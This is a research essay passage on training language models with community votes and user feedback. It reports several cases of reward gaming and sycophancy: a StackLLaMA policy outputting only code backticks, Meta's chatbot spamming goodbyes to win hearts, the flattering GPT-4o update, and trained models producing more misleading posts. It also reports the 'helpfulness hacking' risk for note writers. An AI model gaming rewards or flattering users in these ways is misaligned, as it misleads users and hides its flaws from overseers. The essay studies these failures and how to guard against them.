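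Now let the policy write 64 answers to a question and keep the one with the highest reward. On average, the winner's reward is about 2.35 standard deviations above the mean. The share of this lead that consists of accuracy depends on the correlation between $Q$ and $R$, so the expected change in accuracy is

$$2.35 \times \frac{1 - b\rho}{\sqrt{1 + b^2 - 2b\rho}}$$

The table compares this with how often the same reward would pick the more accurate of two random answers.

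| Weight on appeal ($b$) | Conflict with accuracy ($\rho$) | Picks the more accurate of two | Change in accuracy, best of 64 | Change in appeal, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 85% | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 65% | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 83% | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 65% | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 46% | −0.3 | +2.0 |

Accuracy falls only in the last row. A fall requires $b\rho$ to be greater than 1, so appeal must come at the expense of accuracy and carry enough weight. If appeal and accuracy are unrelated, rewarding appeal weakens the selection for accuracy but never makes answers less accurate than before.

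In the last row, the reward favours the more accurate of two answers slightly less often than a coin toss would. Picking the higher-scoring of two answers lowers accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations, which a developer might never notice. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 lowers it by four times as much, enough to move a typical answer from the 50th percentile to about the 39th.

### Why accuracy can rise first and fall later

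With bell curves, more selection always moves accuracy in the same direction. Real policies often improve at first and then get worse, a pattern called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the standard experiment on it. It used a large "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Optimising too hard against the smaller models eventually lowered the gold-standard score, with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

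A few extreme answers are enough to produce the pattern. Suppose half of a policy's answers are accurate and get a reward of 1, 49% are inaccurate and get 0, and 1% are inaccurate but impressive enough to get 5.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer is accurate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

If the model generates 8 answers, an impressive but false one is rarely among them, and the reward mostly separates right from wrong. If it generates 256, such an answer nearly always appears and gets the highest reward. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one, so a test on pairs would hardly detect the problem.

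Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general rule. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer has some bad property and 0 if it doesn't, and let $U$ be the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than this one. The best of $N$ then changes the frequency of the property by

$$N \times \text{Cov}\left(g,\ U^{N-1}\right)$$

The exponent $N-1$ puts almost all the weight on the highest-scoring answers. With 64 answers, one at the 99th percentile counts about 400 times as much as one at the 90th. A developer therefore needs to know what the highest-scoring answers have in common, which average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show.

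Some methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits them:

$$\text{gain} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its original version, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. On this curve, a policy loses its entire gain when it moves about 2.7 times as far as the distance at which the gain is largest. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

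### Bias that a policy can and can't exploit

A policy can't exploit differences in exposure that are unrelated to an answer's text. The reward model's only input is the text, so these differences act as random errors in the labels, and reward models tolerate many such errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels replaced at random scored 80% on RewardBench. With half replaced, it scored 76%, and it fell to 53%, close to guessing, only when all the labels were random.

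Policies can be similarly robust. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers, which mark a policy's maths answers or code during training. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but errors that the policy could learn to trigger made training stall or collapse. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. A model called Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% under correct rewards, but a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

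*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), one of the studies in the review, tests a reward error that depends on the text of the answer. The researchers gave models arithmetic problems and rewarded any answer containing the word "python", even if it was wrong. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When wrong answers containing the word earned the reward only 80% of the time, training slowed a lot but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the error, probably because a wrong answer with the word then earned half a reward on average, less than a model that usually got the arithmetic right could earn by trying to solve the problem.

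Forum votes reward features such as length only some of the time, so the average bonus for them is small. Optimisation can still push a policy towards length, headings or a confident tone, because the policy can add these without becoming less accurate. A small bonus shouldn't lead it to sacrifice accuracy where accuracy earns more. But where accuracy earns very little because voters can't recognise it, that small bonus may be the largest one available.

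The text of an answer can also reflect how much exposure it got, for example through a well-known author's style or phrases typical of late answers. The policy can reproduce these features without the badges or timing that earned the original answers their votes.

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, tried to remove the effect of exposure before training. They built a prototype that learns to write posts for the social network Bluesky from the likes, reposts and replies that real posts received. Because some authors have far more followers than others, they scored each post by its engagement minus its author's average on up to five recent posts with links.

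Subtracting an author's usual number of reactions only partly solves the problem. If an author who usually gets 1,000 reactions gets 1,500, the post scores 500. If an author who usually gets 10 gets 30, the post scores only 20, even though it got three times its author's usual number and the first post got one and a half times. The prototype then rewards new posts for resembling successful old ones, so it would also reward a post that resembled a false claim that had done well. Krishnan and Evans reported better content but left a full evaluation for later.

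### More votes don't remove the bias

A developer could hope to overcome bad labels with a larger number of votes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this can help. They treat optimisation as choosing among answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve, using comparisons that may contain random errors. The gain in true reward is then at most

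$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. Taking the best of 64 gives a $K$ of about 3.2, so the gain can't exceed 2.5 standard deviations, which is close to the 2.35 in the two-factor model.

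If the number of comparisons sets the limit, adding more raises it slowly. Going from 1 million comparisons to the 15 million used for WorldPM would raise the limit by about 9% if every answer were relevant to every question, and by about 16% if one answer in a thousand were relevant to each question. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

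The theory allows for random error in the labels but not for bias. Applied to forum votes, it therefore describes how quickly a policy can get better at winning them, whether or not voters reward accuracy.

### Policies trained on Stack Exchange votes

StackLLaMA, the Hugging Face project whose reward model ranked history answers worse than sorting them by length did, also trained a policy. The project's guide, *StackLlama*, describes runs in which the reward suddenly jumped. The answers from those runs were mostly repetitions of the three backticks that mark the start of a block of code. Stack Exchange answers with code usually rank high, and the reward model had learned to give high scores to the backticks themselves.

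Voters presumably upvoted code because it helped them, and they never had to judge an answer made only of backticks. Among answers written by people, the bias towards backticks was harmless and even useful. It led to absurd results only when a policy could produce backticks without code. The developers also penalised the policy for moving too far from the original model, and they had many failed runs before the version they released.

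This failure is less worrying than one that leaves the answer readable, because it is easy to spot. A policy that learned to write confident, well-formatted code with a hidden flaw would also earn a high reward, and nobody would notice the flaw at a glance.

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, ran a smaller experiment on Stack Overflow scores. They used GPT Neo, a very small language model with 125 million parameters, and 6,946 training examples from questions about Python. They removed every question or answer that contained code, links or images, so their policy couldn't have repeated StackLLaMA's mistake.

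The researchers built two reward models. One predicted an answer's score, divided by the number of answers to the question and then rescaled. The other learned from preference pairs, labelled with a version of the logarithmic rule that Askell and colleagues introduced. Only 1,804 pairs compared two human-written answers, so the researchers added 6,872 answers written by a language model and treated them as worse than the human ones.

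Reinforcement learning was stable with the predicted scores, but with the reward model trained on pairs it never stabilised, and the policy began to produce repetitive and incoherent text. That reward model had been right on 95% of held-out pairs, but this may be weak evidence that it had learned to predict votes. If the held-out pairs had the same mix as the training pairs, about four-fifths of them compared a person's answer with a machine's, and most of the machine's answers were uninformative or wrong. A model could do well on those pairs by recognising machine text, which would not help it rank one machine answer above another.

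The stable run raised the average predicted score from 0.126 to 0.187. The answers' word overlap with those on Stack Overflow rose slightly on one measure and fell slightly on two others. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk marked answers to 100 questions as useful or not, but used the marks to compare ways of ranking answers and didn't report what share of each model's answers were useful. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn to raise a reward derived from votes, but not whether its answers got better.

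### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Companies that run chatbots have better data on the effects of optimisation, because their users react to answers from the model being optimised. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta with "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. About one reply in 1,000 gets one.

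The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a user would add a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. Real users sent each version at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
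|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The fall in the helpfulness score shows that hearts and expert judgement diverged as the weight on hearts grew. It doesn't prove that users got less help, because the score came from another reward model, trained on the judgements of paid experts. The trained chatbots became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues warned that hearts used alone would mainly reward a positive tone.

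Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight kept answering with variations of "Bye! Take care". People tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one in the training data, and the reward model learned to favour the goodbyes themselves.

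The "bye" problem also shows that controlling for length isn't enough. Meta's researchers had made sure that length had little effect on their reward model's scores, and the replies stayed within 2% of their original length, but the policy learned to exploit another surface feature.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

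The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs data can favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

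In the two-factor model, weakening the main signal has the same effect as raising $b$. With $\rho$ at 0.6, raising $b$ from 1 to 2 turns an accuracy gain of 1.1 into a loss of 0.3. A developer could therefore add a signal that looked useful in a separate test and still turn a gain in accuracy into a loss when combining it with others. OpenAI reported that each change had looked beneficial individually.

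We don't know how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the model trained with and without those ratings. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of user feedback than Meta's experiment, which changed only the weight on heart reactions.

OpenAI's update is stronger evidence about testing. Before the launch, the company let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the users' reactions. If a reward overvalues agreeableness, a test that counts how many users are pleased will overvalue it too.

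### Simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied how competing for approval affects language models' truthfulness. They had two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 different people who compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained each of the first two models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each message.

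GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading content before and after training. These are the results for the second version. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the original.

| Task | Writer | Gain in points | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
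| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one post about a bombing, the trained model put the death toll at 80, while the news article had reported at least 78. In a sales pitch, it invented a silicone case.

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or about three more misleading posts in every hundred. Some of the other headline figures combine results from different runs. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain is Llama's and the rise is Qwen's, from the simpler version of the training.

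Llama's posts became both more popular and more truthful. This fits the two-factor model, in which approval and accuracy can rise together unless appeal comes at accuracy's expense. Qwen's sales pitches are harder to explain. In the simpler version of the training, the share that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, although their success against the original model barely changed (0.08 points). Perhaps training a model on its own messages makes it more likely to mislead, regardless of which messages the audience chose. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would test this.

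A simulated audience may also reward things that people wouldn't. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches. Real people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost exactly the share the simulation predicted. They didn't report a similar check for elections or social media, where the increases in false content were larger.

YouTube likes resemble forum votes more closely, since bystanders give them to public comments. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) compared a language model trained on the most-liked comments with one trained on random comments. The first scored 7.25 for engagement and the second 2.20. The score appears to be an estimate rather than a count of real likes, so the result shows that a model can imitate the style of popular comments, but not that real readers would like the imitations.

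### Flattering the user or the crowd

Training on forum votes might not produce the kind of flattery seen in GPT-4o, because most voters didn't ask the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a question also judges the answers. If people prefer answers that match their own beliefs, someone whose question rests on a misconception will tend to favour an answer that shares it, but an independent judge may not hold that misconception.

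The researchers did measure how often existing reward models favour agreement. They added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then applied best-of-n sampling, more selection made the policy agree with the mistake more often on those questions and less often on the rest. Optimising against a single reward model can therefore make a policy less truthful on some questions and more truthful on others.

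Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop optimisation from increasing sycophancy. Applying it requires a program that can reliably detect when an answer endorses a false belief, and the language model being trained could learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

Optimising a language model for forum votes would push it to agree with the voters more than with the person asking. If most voters on a history forum believe a myth, training on their votes would reward the model for repeating it to everyone, including a user who doubts it. Penalising agreement with the user would not prevent this. On a programming forum where enough voters run the code, answers without the errors that running it exposes may also appeal more to voters, and stronger optimisation could then improve both appeal and accuracy.

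## Voting systems that separate quality from popularity

Readers press the same button whether they find an answer useful or merely agree with it, so a reward model can't use the vote total to separate the two. Some sites get more information from votes. The forum LessWrong asks readers two questions instead of one, and Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, takes into account who is voting.

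### Two votes on LessWrong

LessWrong is a forum for long discussions about reasoning, science and AI. When it had only one kind of vote, readers faced a dilemma if a comment argued well for a conclusion they thought was wrong. An upvote would encourage the author but might spread the mistake, while a downvote would discourage people from defending unpopular positions.

LessWrong added a second vote to all new comment threads in June 2022, after trials such as *Open Thread—Jan 2022*. The first vote records a reader's overall view of a comment, including whether it contributes to the discussion and whether they want to see more like it. The second records whether they agree with what the comment says. Only the first affects the order of comments and the author's karma, the site's reputation points.

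The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, adopted the same system later that year. One user there wrote that they couldn't imagine wanting to promote a comment they strongly disagreed with. Other readers upvoted that user's comment and also voted to disagree with it.

Such cases seem to be exceptions, because the two scores are strongly related on that forum. Readers may overrate comments they agree with, or true comments may tend to be both useful and easy to agree with. Differences in how many people see each comment could also produce much of the relationship. Suppose 100 people see each of four comments and 1,000 people see each of four others. Within each group, the four comments cover every combination of a 5% or 10% net chance of an overall upvote and a 5% or 10% net chance of an agreement vote. The two votes are then unrelated among comments with the same size of audience, but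 the expected scores have a correlation of 0.78 across all eight comments. To find out how far the two judgements diverge, a researcher would need to compare comments that similar numbers of people saw.

Voters also don't always keep the two votes separate. Some LessWrong users said they deliberately factored agreement into their overall vote because they preferred to recommend comments they believed. Others complained that a comment often makes several claims, so a single agreement vote doesn't show which ones the voter accepts. In addition, an established member's strong vote counts as much as several ordinary ones.

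A developer could train a reward model to predict overall and agreement votes separately, then reward only the overall vote or compare only comments with similar agreement. This should reduce the reward for repeating popular opinions, but it could also discard information about accuracy. Programmers who disagree with a comment about what a function does probably think it is wrong, but if they disagree with a comment about politics, they may just hold different values. The developer would want to keep the first kind of disagreement and ignore the second, but the same button records both. Nobody seems to have published a reward model trained on the two votes, so we don't know whether it would improve on one trained on ordinary scores.

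### How Community Notes counts ratings

X launched Community Notes as a pilot in January 2021. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. According to *Community Notes by X*, an explanation of the algorithm, a rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. X shows a note to everyone only if its helpfulness score passes a threshold. Meta's guide to its own version, *Community Notes*, also says that people who have disagreed in the past must agree that a note is helpful.

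The score isn't an average of the ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, include several members of X's Community Notes team, and they give the core of the algorithm as

$$\text{rating} \approx \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \times f_n$$

Here $\mu$ reflects how generous raters are overall, and the rater intercept $i_u$ reflects how generous this rater is compared with the others. The rater factor $f_u$ describes the rater's viewpoint, and the note factor $f_n$ the viewpoint the note appeals to. If both have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. The note intercept $i_n$ is the support that the other terms cannot account for, and it serves as the helpfulness score.

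The algorithm estimates all the factors from the ratings by finding raters who tend to agree with each other. It uses no labels marking raters as left-wing or right-wing, but on X the main division it finds corresponds closely to politics, with left-leaning raters on the negative side.

In a simplified example, every left-leaning rater has a factor of −1, every right-leaning rater has a factor of 1, $\mu$ is 0.5, and all rater intercepts are 0.

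| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 90 of 90 | 16 of 20 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| Helpful ratings minus unhelpful ones | 80 | 24 |
| Note factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0 | 0.30 |

A forum would rank note A far above note B. But a note factor of −0.5 completely explains A's ratings, since it predicts 1 for left-leaning raters and 0 for right-leaning ones, so the intercept has nothing left to explain. Both camps liked B equally, so viewpoint can't explain its ratings and the intercept has to account for them.

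When two camps are equally far from the centre, the intercept is the average of their mean ratings, minus 0.5. Each camp has the same influence however many raters it contains, so ten right-leaning raters can cancel out ninety left-leaning ones. Unlike an ordinary score, the intercept is therefore protected from a large crowd with one opinion.

The real algorithm also penalises large values, and it penalises intercepts more than factors so that viewpoint explains as much as possible. Suppose it minimises the squared errors plus $10i_n^2 + 2f_n^2$. Note B's intercept then falls to 0.24 and note A's rises slightly to 0.02. If only 10 people had rated B, in the same proportions, its intercept would be 0.15. Exposure still affects the score because the penalty stays the same when there are fewer ratings, so a note that few people have rated scores lower even if they liked it just as much.

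The method doesn't measure accuracy directly. Note A's intercept would still be 0 if the note were true but right-leaning raters didn't want to accept it. Comparing camps can remove a misconception held by only one of them, but a false note that appealed equally to both would get a high score.

The algorithm also requires records of how each person rated many different notes. X publishes these for Community Notes, but the public data from Stack Exchange and Reddit don't identify who cast each vote, so outside developers can't apply the algorithm to old forum votes. The companies that run the forums presumably could.

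### Accurate notes and missing notes

There is some evidence that the notes X publishes are accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Allen et al. of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found that 97% of the notes examined were entirely accurate. Note writers have a lot of published research to cite on these subjects, so the figure may not hold for breaking news or partisan disputes. It also doesn't show how much the algorithm improved accuracy by requiring agreement between camps, because that would take a comparison with the notes X never displayed.

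Most notes never get a verdict. Miller and colleagues, who run the system, report that among human-written notes that had at least 10 ratings or had already reached a verdict, 10.4% were judged helpful and 9.0% unhelpful. The other four-fifths or so did not yet have enough agreement. Of all undecided notes, 54% had fewer than 10 ratings, effectively the minimum for a note to appear.

These figures don't show how many of the undecided notes deserved to appear. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied this with simulated raters and notes, so they knew which notes were helpful. The algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes. The fraction on X could be different if real raters don't behave like the simulated ones.

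Delay is another drawback. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that reposts of a misleading post fall by 46% after a note appears, but a note can't undo earlier reposts. Delay matters less for training, because a developer can wait until the ratings are complete. The missing notes are a bigger problem, because a developer who treats every undecided note as a bad example may teach a reward model to avoid accurate statements about divisive subjects.

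### Training note writers on community ratings

Li and colleagues proposed using the ratings to train language models to write notes, which they called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Instead of predicting a single score, a reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a new note. The reward would be the note intercept calculated from these predicted ratings. In the example above, a policy would receive a reward of 0.30 for writing note B and zero for note A.

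Li and colleagues had no results yet for their proposed method, but they described two ways it could go wrong. One is "helpfulness hacking", in which a model writes persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that raters like but that aren't true. A more capable model could collect impressive evidence for almost any claim, which would make its errors harder to spot. The other is that all notes converge on the same bland style because nobody objects to it. They suggested also rewarding notes for a new style or a different approach to a subject. That might reduce blandness, but notes in a new style can be just as misleading.

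For the first problem, they suggested giving raters AI assistance. One model would criticise a note and check whether it misrepresented its sources, another would defend the note, and the rater would judge the argument. This could help raters see errors they usually miss, if the critic finds them.

X has since opened the system to automatic writers, which has allowed outside researchers to test language models on real raters. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an automatic writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X, and wrote a note if it found enough evidence. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

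| | Language model's notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Notes that X showed to everyone | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes that raters agreed were unhelpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average score from people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

X showed a smaller share of the model's notes, probably because they had less exposure. Automatic writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both types of note, 66% of the human notes came first and had more time to collect ratings. The last row corrects for this by recalculating the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes did significantly better by this measure, though what people learned from one note may still have changed how they rated another.

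Forums could apply that correction by counting only voters who rated both answers in a preference pair. This would remove differences in exposure, but it requires the same individual records as the Community Notes algorithm and leaves far fewer votes. In this study, it reduced 108,169 ratings to 13,721.

The model's advantage also varied with raters' politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, and left-leaning raters gave them a similar advantage, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters thought the model's notes used more neutral language and cited better sources, but the experiment measured how helpful people found the notes, not how many were true. Li and Bakker also built the system mainly from prompts and searches, so the experiment doesn't show what training on ratings would add.

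The Community Notes team has its own note-writing program, the Community Writer. It uses two versions of the chatbot Grok, a standard one and one with extra training on Community Notes data. Each version writes up to three notes for a post. A small language model, which the team trained on raters' past verdicts and comments, then picks the best note from each version. This is best-of-n sampling against a reward model, with $n$ no larger than 3. Other filters reject notes that seem unnecessary, badly sourced or unlikely to succeed, and the program later deletes notes that get poor early ratings.

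In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of the notes proposed on X and 52% of those that X showed to everyone, while using 22% of all ratings. It is good at getting approval from raters, but it is unclear how much of this comes from the extra training, because the program also chooses posts on which some note is likely to succeed. Comparing the two versions of Grok on the same posts, with the same filters, would isolate the effect of the training. Experts would also have to check the notes for errors, since the program could have reached these numbers by learning either to be accurate or just to sound neutral.

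The system puts some pressure on outside developers to pursue ratings, even if they never train a model on them, because X limits how many notes an automatic writer can submit based on its hit rate. X calculates this rate by subtracting the writer's unhelpful notes from its helpful ones and dividing by all its notes with enough ratings to count. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. New writers must also show that at least 95% of their notes contain working links. This requirement excludes invented web addresses but still allows links to real pages that don't support the note, and the chatbot users in Search Arena liked irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

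Voting systems can collect written feedback as well as ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes in their own words, and Grok uses the suggestions to revise it. A suggestion can identify the exact sentence that is wrong, whereas a low rating only shows that someone was dissatisfied. Forum comments that point out obsolete answers could be valuable to a reward model for the same reason.

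The name "reinforcement learning from community feedback" is now also used for methods that don't compare camps. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) applies the name to training based on how often researchers cite each other's papers. Citations are much closer to ordinary votes than to note intercepts. A paper may collect them because it is good, because its authors are well known, or because other papers already cite it.

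### Checking accuracy separately

A developer can also keep ordinary votes but use the reward model trained on them only to choose among answers that have passed a separate accuracy check. For code, the check could be a set of tests. For factual claims, a program could retrieve documents and compare the answer with them. Where neither works, experts could label a sample of answers, and the developer could train a checker on the labels.

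In the earlier example of over-optimisation, half of a policy's answers were accurate and got a reward of 1, while 1% were inaccurate but impressive enough to get 5. Suppose a checker passes every accurate answer and catches 90% of the inaccurate ones, impressive or not.

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer is accurate, votes only | Chosen answer is accurate, with the checker |
|---|---|---|
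| 8 | 92% | 99% |
| 64 | 53% | 94% |
| 256 | 8% | 77% |

The checker greatly improves accuracy, but accuracy still falls as the number of answers grows, because an impressive false answer eventually gets through. If the checker instead catches every inaccurate answer except the impressive ones, it misses only 2% of inaccurate answers rather than 10%, yet the results are the same as with no checker. The checker's usefulness depends mostly on whether it is fooled by the same answers as the voters.

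Automated checks could easily miss the same errors that voters miss. Simple tests would pass both the insecure connection code and the byte-count snippet. A language model that judges answers may score one higher for its confident tone, as a human reader might. A useful check has to test something that voters don't, such as whether the connection code accepts an impostor's certificate, whether the snippet handles file sizes just below a million bytes, or whether a cited page supports the claim.

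How the developer combines the two signals also matters. If passing the check added a bonus to the reward, the impressive false answer would still win unless the bonus was greater than 4, the difference between its reward and that of an accurate answer. To set a large enough bonus, the developer would have to guess how high the vote-based reward can get on answers nobody has seen yet. Rejecting answers that fail the check avoids this problem, but it is too harsh if the check often rejects good answers. For example, a history answer might fail just because the program couldn't find the right book.

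Developers have tried some of these remedies on reward models, but others remain proposals or have only been tested on rankings:

| Remedy | Tried on a reward model? |
|---|---|
| Telling the model which community voted | Yes, with small gains in predicting Reddit votes |
| Adding pairs with planted errors | Yes, as part of a mixture that improved agreement with annotators |
| Training on votes first, then on annotated comparisons | Yes, with clear gains on maths when annotations were scarce |
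| Correcting votes for position and herding | Apparently not; Liu and colleagues tested it on rankings |
| Separating quality from agreement | Apparently not |
| Rewarding predicted agreement between camps | In part; the Community Writer learns from ratings, but its overall results don't isolate the effect |
| Using forum votes only among answers that pass an accuracy check | Apparently not as a controlled comparison |

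The last remedy would be fairly easy to test where good checks exist. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* notes that developers already use known answers, unit tests and formal proof checkers to train models on maths and code, which has greatly improved their performance. A researcher could train one policy on test results alone, another on Stack Exchange votes alone, and a third on votes among the answers that pass the tests. New tests, written by people who hadn't seen the first set, would show whether the third policy stayed accurate. Programmers who needed the answers could judge which policy's explanations were most useful.

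Historical answers are harder to check because there is no test to run, but r/AskHistorians already divides the work between moderators and voters in roughly this way. A developer could train a checker on the deleted answers and a reward model on the votes for the surviving ones. Moderators also delete answers for reasons other than inaccuracy, such as brevity, so the developer would need the reason for each deletion. Otherwise the checker might learn to label brief answers as false.
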